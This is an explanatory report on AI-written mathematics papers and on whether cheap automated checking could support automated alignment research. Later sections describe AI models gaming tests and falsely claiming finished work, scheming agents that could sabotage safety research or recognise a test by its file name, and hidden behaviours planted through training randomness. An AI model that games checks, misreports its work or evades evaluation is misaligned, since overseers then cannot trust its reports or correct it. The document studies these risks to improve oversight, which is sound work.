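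This mistake is easy to spot, and comparing one line with a paper takes far less time than checking a long proof. The formal statements of research theorems are harder to check because they may depend on pages of new definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake. A checker also has to make sure the author hasn't assumed the difficult part as an axiom or left a gap in the proof, but Lean can list the axioms and gaps automatically.

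A valid proof can also lack proper citations. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI's model had formalised every argument in Lean, which checks proofs but not citations. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model spent about 88 hours finding the solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. But a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does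 not add up*.

Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the result may be correct, but the paper's own argument has not been formally checked. Mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the result is true could be studying a flawed argument.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

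Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. For these, experts can focus on whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the result is new, and whether the written argument explains it. For the other 58%, they also have to check the proof step by step. If each group has one main result, about 216 proofs need this extra check, which would take one person more than four years at five working days per proof.

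OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs and correct claims. A complete Lean proof can't contain such a sign error, but the accompanying written version can.

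Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts. If the audit found them within a day, OpenAI could have run it before publishing. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

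The problems the model failed to solve could also affect how many errors the collection contains. Suppose the model wrote a plausible but wrong proof for each of 3,600 unsolved problems, and OpenAI's checks let 1% of these through. The collection would then contain 36 wrong results, or about one in six of the unformalised main results if none of the 36 had a Lean proof. The real number could be far lower, but outsiders can't estimate it without knowing how often the model produced a wrong proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

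### Independent checks since October

Outside experts have examined only part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one that was formally verified, according to Infobae. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group didn't endorse the results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

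Some of the manuscripts are too unclear for experts to check. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination. An expert would have to read the proof to settle whether that assessment was right.

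By late November, experts still hadn't checked the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The proof was one of the most prominent results in the release. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. If other mathematicians use the result in the same way, an error in the proof could spread into human-written papers, as the sign error had spread to two other manuscripts.

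OpenAI handled a later result more cautiously. In late October it announced a 1,147-page proof related to Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics, but didn't publish it. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof keeps other researchers from building on a possible error, but they also can't check it until the committee decides.

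## Whether cheap checking would relieve alignment research

Alignment researchers often disagree about what would show that an AI system is safe, whereas mathematicians agree on what makes a proof correct, even if few of them have time to check one. The benefit of easier checking to alignment research therefore depends on how much of that research can be judged by an agreed standard, as a proof can.

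### Leike's case that evaluation is easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that people only have to build an AI system that does alignment research and evaluate what it produces, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves. This would save a lot of time if, as he claims, "evaluation is easier than generation".

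He gives examples from many fields. Football fans can tell which team is winning even if they play badly themselves, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei adds sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes much longer than checking the solution.

Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS. He estimates that writing a paper for the conference takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers independently, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

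That figure is less impressive than it looks, because both committees rejected most papers. If each had accepted 25% at random, they would have agreed on 62.5% of papers (0.25² + 0.75²). The reviews did contain information, as Leike says, but two committees can also agree because both missed the same bug.

Leike doesn't claim that these examples prove his point for alignment research, and he gives two reasons for caution. First, an adversary can make work much harder to evaluate. For instance, somebody who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will approve the code. Second, reviewers may have no safe way to test the work. If running a program could be dangerous, they have to find its flaws by reading it, which might be harder than writing a new program.

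He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else that they had. This is a good reason to care about evaluation, but it isn't evidence that evaluation is easy.

The idea soon became part of OpenAI's plans. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) describes a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever that gave itself four years to align superintelligent AI. The team planned to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are a limited version of this, working on failures that people already know how to measure.

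### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that verification is easier in general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with the more optimistic Paul Christiano to this question. If solutions are usually easy to verify, people can delegate almost any work and reject what is bad, but otherwise they will accept work with faults they can't see.

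Wentworth objects that the standard examples from computer science are problems whose solutions are easy to verify in the first place. Other problems are easier to solve than to verify. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

An optimist can reply that nobody has to accept every possible program. A reviewer can return one that is too hard to check and ask for a simpler one, or for evidence. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but someone given only the product may not be able to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the author also supplies the factors, a computer can check them quickly. Leike would similarly discard any AI research that people can't rigorously evaluate.

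Checking works only if the reviewer knows what evidence would be sufficient. A single successful attack proves that a program has a security hole, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every attack. Most AI checkers in this field look for specific errors, which a person can often confirm quickly. A claim that a model is safe is more like a claim that a program has no security holes.

Shopping also provides examples for both sides. A buyer can compare two phones in minutes but can't tell in a shop whether a chair will cause back pain after a year. Leike himself mentions nutritional supplements, which buyers can't test without laboratory equipment, and says such markets often fill with poor products. He and Wentworth could therefore agree that evaluation is sometimes hard, but they disagree about how much of alignment research is hard to evaluate.

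### Which research people know how to evaluate

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, answers this by dividing research into three kinds:

- *Number-go-up:* research whose main test is whether a clear measure improved, such as a benchmark score.
- *Normal science:* research that people evaluate with experiments, predictions or mathematics.
- *Conceptual research:* research that people can evaluate only by thinking about it, as in much of philosophy and in forecasts about the distant future.

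Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about conceptual research, where they have rarely reached a clear consensus. He therefore suggests automating the empirical work first and using that work to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

Some of those methods would examine the research, and others the system that produced it. For example, people could measure how reliable an AI researcher is on questions with known answers, then study whether that reliability carries over to harder questions. Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance alone can always close the gap. He finds it hard to imagine average crowd workers successfully evaluating new research in string theory, whatever help they had.

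A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The reader had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals and found very different numbers. Somebody has to work out what each experiment measured before using any of them. If that is typical, the difficult questions are spread through ordinary empirical papers, and automating only the easy papers won't avoid them. In the same discussion, Carlsmith accepted that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research.

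### Crisp and fuzzy parts of one paper

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Following Leike, it divides tasks rather than papers, separating crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't.

Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to evaluate. For example, people can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because collecting more opinions won't correct those errors.

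Most alignment papers would contain both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Suppose a team trains a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. The team tests the probe by telling the model to give false answers to trivia questions, and concludes that it would expose a model that was hiding dangerous goals.

| Part of the paper | Question for a checker | Type |
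|---|---|---|
| Proof | Does the stated limit on the probe's error rate follow from the assumptions? | Crisp |
| Code | Did the team accidentally train the probe on its test questions? | Crisp |
| Statistics | Is the confidence interval correct for this sample? | Crisp |
| Choice of proxy | Does lying about trivia on request resemble hiding a goal? | Fuzzy |
| Conclusion about safety | Is the probe good enough to rely on when deploying the model? | Fuzzy |

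Researchers measure a proxy when they can't measure what they care about. The proxy here could fail even if the proof, code and statistics are perfect. A model might represent a lie it was told to tell differently from one it tells for its own purposes, and the probe would then detect only the first. Rerunning the experiment would give the same reassuring result.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that seemingly crisp work also involves judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to test for them and how to interpret the answers. A checker can confirm that the agent's code ran correctly and still miss that it tested for the wrong behaviours.

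### How much time cheap checking would save

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, of which checking takes 40%. If 60% of the checking is crisp, that is 24 days of crisp checking, 16 of fuzzy checking and 60 of everything else. Let s be the share of the project that goes to crisp checking (0.24), and suppose that AI makes this part k times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If crisp checking becomes 10 times as fast (k = 10), the project becomes about 1.28 times as fast. Even if crisp checking took no time, the project would be only about 1.32 times as fast, because the other 76 days would remain. Reviewers who used FactReview needed 74% less time, and the same saving on the 24 days of crisp checking would make the project 1.22 times as fast.

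The result changes if AI also speeds up the research itself:

| Hypothetical case | Research | Crisp checking | Fuzzy checking | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 24 | 16 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Crisp checking ten times faster | 60 | 2.4 | 16 | 78.4 | 1.28 |
| Crisp checking free | 60 | 0 | 16 | 76 | 1.32 |
| Research ten times faster | 6 | 24 | 16 | 46 | 2.17 |
| Research and crisp checking ten times faster | 6 | 2.4 | 16 | 24.4 | 4.10 |

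Speeding up crisp checking matters much more once research is fast, because it then cuts the total from 46 days to 24.4. But fuzzy checking would take up about two-thirds of the remaining time, and unless it sped up too, the project could never become more than 6.25 times as fast.

These shares are invented, and the calculation covers only time saved. A team that spends almost no time checking its code would save almost none if checking took no time. It might still benefit a great deal, because it could run checks that it used to skip.

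### Why hidden errors may be worse in automated research

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. The agents would help produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment looks good, developers deploy that system and use it to study its successor.

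A scheming agent could sabotage this research. Bowkis and colleagues set that danger aside and argue that the plan could fail even with honest agents, because people may approve a convincing safety assessment that contains an error nobody noticed. Human researchers make such errors too, but there are several reasons to expect more from AI.

One reason is that developers train agents on human approval. Agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, but nothing teaches them to avoid the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Training then removes 90 of the first kind and none of the second:

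| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 120 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 92 | 11 |
| Errors missed | 28 | 19 |

The research has improved, because reviewers now miss 19 errors instead of 28. But the errors they catch have fallen by 88%, while those they miss have fallen by only 32%. Someone who judged the agent by the errors reviewers reported would trust it too much. The same could happen if developers trained an agent against an AI checker.

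Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the test file `scheming_test.py`. A model that sees the name could realise it is being tested and behave well. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer concentrating on the statistics may never look at the file name. More advanced agents might use arguments that no person can follow.

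AI agents can also produce far more papers than people can read carefully, which pressures reviewers to hurry. If agents start to design the measures of success as well, a flaw in one measure can spread to every later study that uses it.

Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence that current models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These are extreme tasks, newer models have replaced both systems, and people caught the behaviour. The figures make careless or dishonest research more plausible, but they don't show that AI-written alignment papers contain more hidden errors than human-written ones. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which an AI reviewer noticed many of the flaws that experts later criticised, doesn't show this either.

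The argument is stronger on what happens after an error goes undetected. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea because of an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Being wrong for decades delayed physics, but physicists were still able to correct the mistake. If alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a very capable system is safe, they may learn of the mistake only after deploying it, when it could be too late to correct.

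Researchers can still learn from failures in weaker models, where mistakes are less dangerous and often easy to see. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but warn that methods that work on these models may fail on models that surpass people.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same false theory of how models behave, they could all mislead in the same direction.

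The odds that a model is safe are the probability that it is safe divided by the probability that it isn't. Suppose these start at 1 to 1, and each of ten papers, taken alone, would double them. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. If all ten rest on one assumption and the other nine merely repeat the evidence in the first, the odds only double, which leaves a 33% chance that the model is unsafe.

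Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Suppose a safe model always produces a favourable result. An unsafe one does so half the time if the shared assumption is true, and every time if it is false. Let a be the probability that the assumption is false. Ten favourable papers then multiply the odds by

1 / ((1 − a)/1,024 + a)

| Relationship between the ten papers | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the model is unsafe |
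|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 1% chance that a shared assumption is false | 91 | 1.1% |
| 10% chance that a shared assumption is false | 9.9 | 9.2% |
| Nine papers repeat the evidence in the first | 2 | 33% |

If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, further papers that rely on it can't multiply the odds by more than 10, no matter how many there are. A single experiment that tests the assumption would be worth more than hundreds of such papers.

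Cheap checking could make this problem worse if people treat ten verified papers as ten independent reasons for confidence. It could also help, because software can list papers that use the same dataset or method. Bowkis and colleagues expect other connections between papers to remain unknown, especially when the same model wrote them all. Papers written by one model depend on the same training data and may share the same blind spots.

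People who read only a few key papers would have fewer connections to understand. But if an agent chooses those papers, the readers have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### What cheap checking could still do

Crisp errors still matter. If a bug produces the result in the lie-detector paper, nobody needs to debate whether trivia questions are a good proxy. A false proof can mislead even an expert with excellent judgement on fuzzy questions. Checkers already find such errors in machine-learning and mathematics papers, and there is little reason to think alignment papers are free of them. Nobody has measured how often correcting them would change a conclusion about safety.

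If AI did the crisp checking, experts would also have more time for fuzzy questions. In the earlier example, a team that saved all 24 days of crisp checking and spent them on fuzzy checking would have 40 days for it instead of 16. But the team might use the time to write another paper, and more time does little good if experts are systematically wrong. An experiment could give all reviewers the same number of hours, give some of them an AI report on the crisp parts, and measure whether those with the report judge the conclusion better. The reviewing trials so far haven't tested this.

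AI could also make fuzzy questions easier to evaluate. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges the step on which they disagree. Other methods break a large question into smaller ones that people can answer with AI help. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes easier evaluation as a common theme of these proposals, which are known together as scalable oversight.

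A debate about the lie-detector paper might depend on whether the model's internal activity looks the same when it lies on instruction as when it lies spontaneously. Researchers could partly settle this with an experiment, but they would still have to decide which spontaneous lies to test and whether those resemble a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods suffice, because some of the smaller questions will remain fuzzy and no method yet combines uncertain answers properly when their errors are related.

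Developers might instead train agents on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm this without being able to evaluate answers to the fuzzy questions. Leike compares relying on such generalisation without evaluation to "flying blind".

They propose several ways to test these ideas:

- *Experts as the answer key.* Give non-experts questions that only experts can judge well, and measure how much debate or decomposition helps.
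- *Finished projects.* Have agents continue real research projects whose outcomes became known after their training ended.
- *Hidden errors.* Have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help.
- *Related events.* Test whether agents can predict events that depend on one another, which requires them to combine related evidence correctly.

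The hidden-error test would extend the planted-error tests from single papers to a body of evidence. Success would be encouraging, but questions that experts can answer today may be easier than questions about systems more capable than any expert.

### AI that verifies claims instead of imitating reviews

How much reviewers gain from AI also depends on what developers train it to do. In January 2026, You and colleagues argued against training models to predict human scores or imitate human reviews. Overworked reviewers often judge a paper by signs of quality, such as a small benchmark gain or difficult-looking mathematics, and a model that imitates them will learn to do the same.

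They illustrate this with a paper that reports a 0.5% improvement in image recognition. An imitating model might praise the result and complain about missing citations. A verifying model would rerun the experiment with different random seeds and settings to see whether the improvement persists. You and colleagues recommend four kinds of output that a reviewer can inspect:

- a map that links each main claim to its evidence
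- quick tests for common faults, such as test data leaking into training
- repeated runs that show how much a result varies
- stress tests under changed conditions, including searches for counterexamples

They support this with a simple model of a conference. R is the number of claims it receives in a given period, C is the number of expert hours needed for decisive evidence about one claim, and B is the number of expert hours available. The pressure on reviewers is

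Λ = RC / B

Reviewers can verify every claim if Λ is 1 or less, and otherwise only a share q = 1/Λ. Let r be the variance of reviewers' errors when they don't verify, divided by the variance in the papers' real value. According to You and colleagues, the correlation between a paper's score and its value is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

If reviewers have 1,000 hours to check 300 claims at ten hours each, and r = 1, they can verify a third of the claims, and the correlation is 0.83. If AI halves the hours per claim, the correlation rises to 0.95. But if AI also doubles the number of claims, the correlation falls back to 0.83.

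(The formula treats every score as a blend of verification and guesswork. If reviewers fully verify some papers and guess about the others, the exponent disappears and the first correlation is 0.77. The effect of faster checking is similar either way.)

You and colleagues also allow for weak evidence by dividing the resources a test requires by how decisive it is. An honesty test that takes one hour and is a tenth as decisive as perfect evidence would count as taking ten hours. This suggests that ten such tests are as good as one decisive test, which could be true if their errors were independent. But alignment tests may share a false assumption, in which case running them ten times as often could add almost nothing.

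Their recommendation is still sensible for precise claims, because a person can check a log or a counterexample more easily than an opinion. They also suggest auditing a random sample of accepted papers, so that authors can't count on a fragile result going unnoticed. The equations show how these effects could work, but You and colleagues have not measured them at a conference. Two of the three are affiliated with CSPaper, an AI reviewing service, so they may have a commercial interest in the subject.

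### Hostile replication as a norm

A stress test can address more of the fuzzy questions than an ordinary replication does. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that every major safety claim face at least one independent, hostile replication, in which the replicating team assumes the claim is wrong and tries to refute it. For the lie-detector paper, the team might look for lies that the probe misses instead of asking the same trivia questions again.

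Navaie argues that alignment needs this more than most of machine learning does because its researchers have to show that something won't happen. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent on an ordinary benchmark, but for a safety claim the 0.1% of failures matter most.

To see how common independent checks are, he examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of alignment papers that cite such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%.

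Navaie classified the papers alone and presents the result as a pilot for a study of at least 30 papers, in which a second person would check the classifications. His measure may also understate how much verification happens. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own result, because other researchers usually attempt one only after the paper is published. Searching for later work that tests each paper would give a more accurate estimate.

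Agents could greatly reduce the human work of hostile replication by generating and running thousands of attacks. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million tests, which no team could run by hand. But this bound applies only to situations like the ones the agents tested. Navaie acknowledges that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might encounter.

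A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If the agent finds a lie that the probe misses, people can check the example and reject the claim that the probe catches every lie. If it finds none, the probe may be reliable, or the agent may not have tried the right cases. Using agents from different developers could help, though they may have been trained on much of the same data.

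Adopting the norm would also cost a laboratory money and delay its publications, while rivals that did not adopt it would avoid both. Navaie therefore treats adoption as a coordination problem and proposes a scoring system that conferences, funders and laboratories could all apply. A good score would mean that outsiders can inspect and challenge the evidence for a safety claim, but it would not certify that the AI system is safe.
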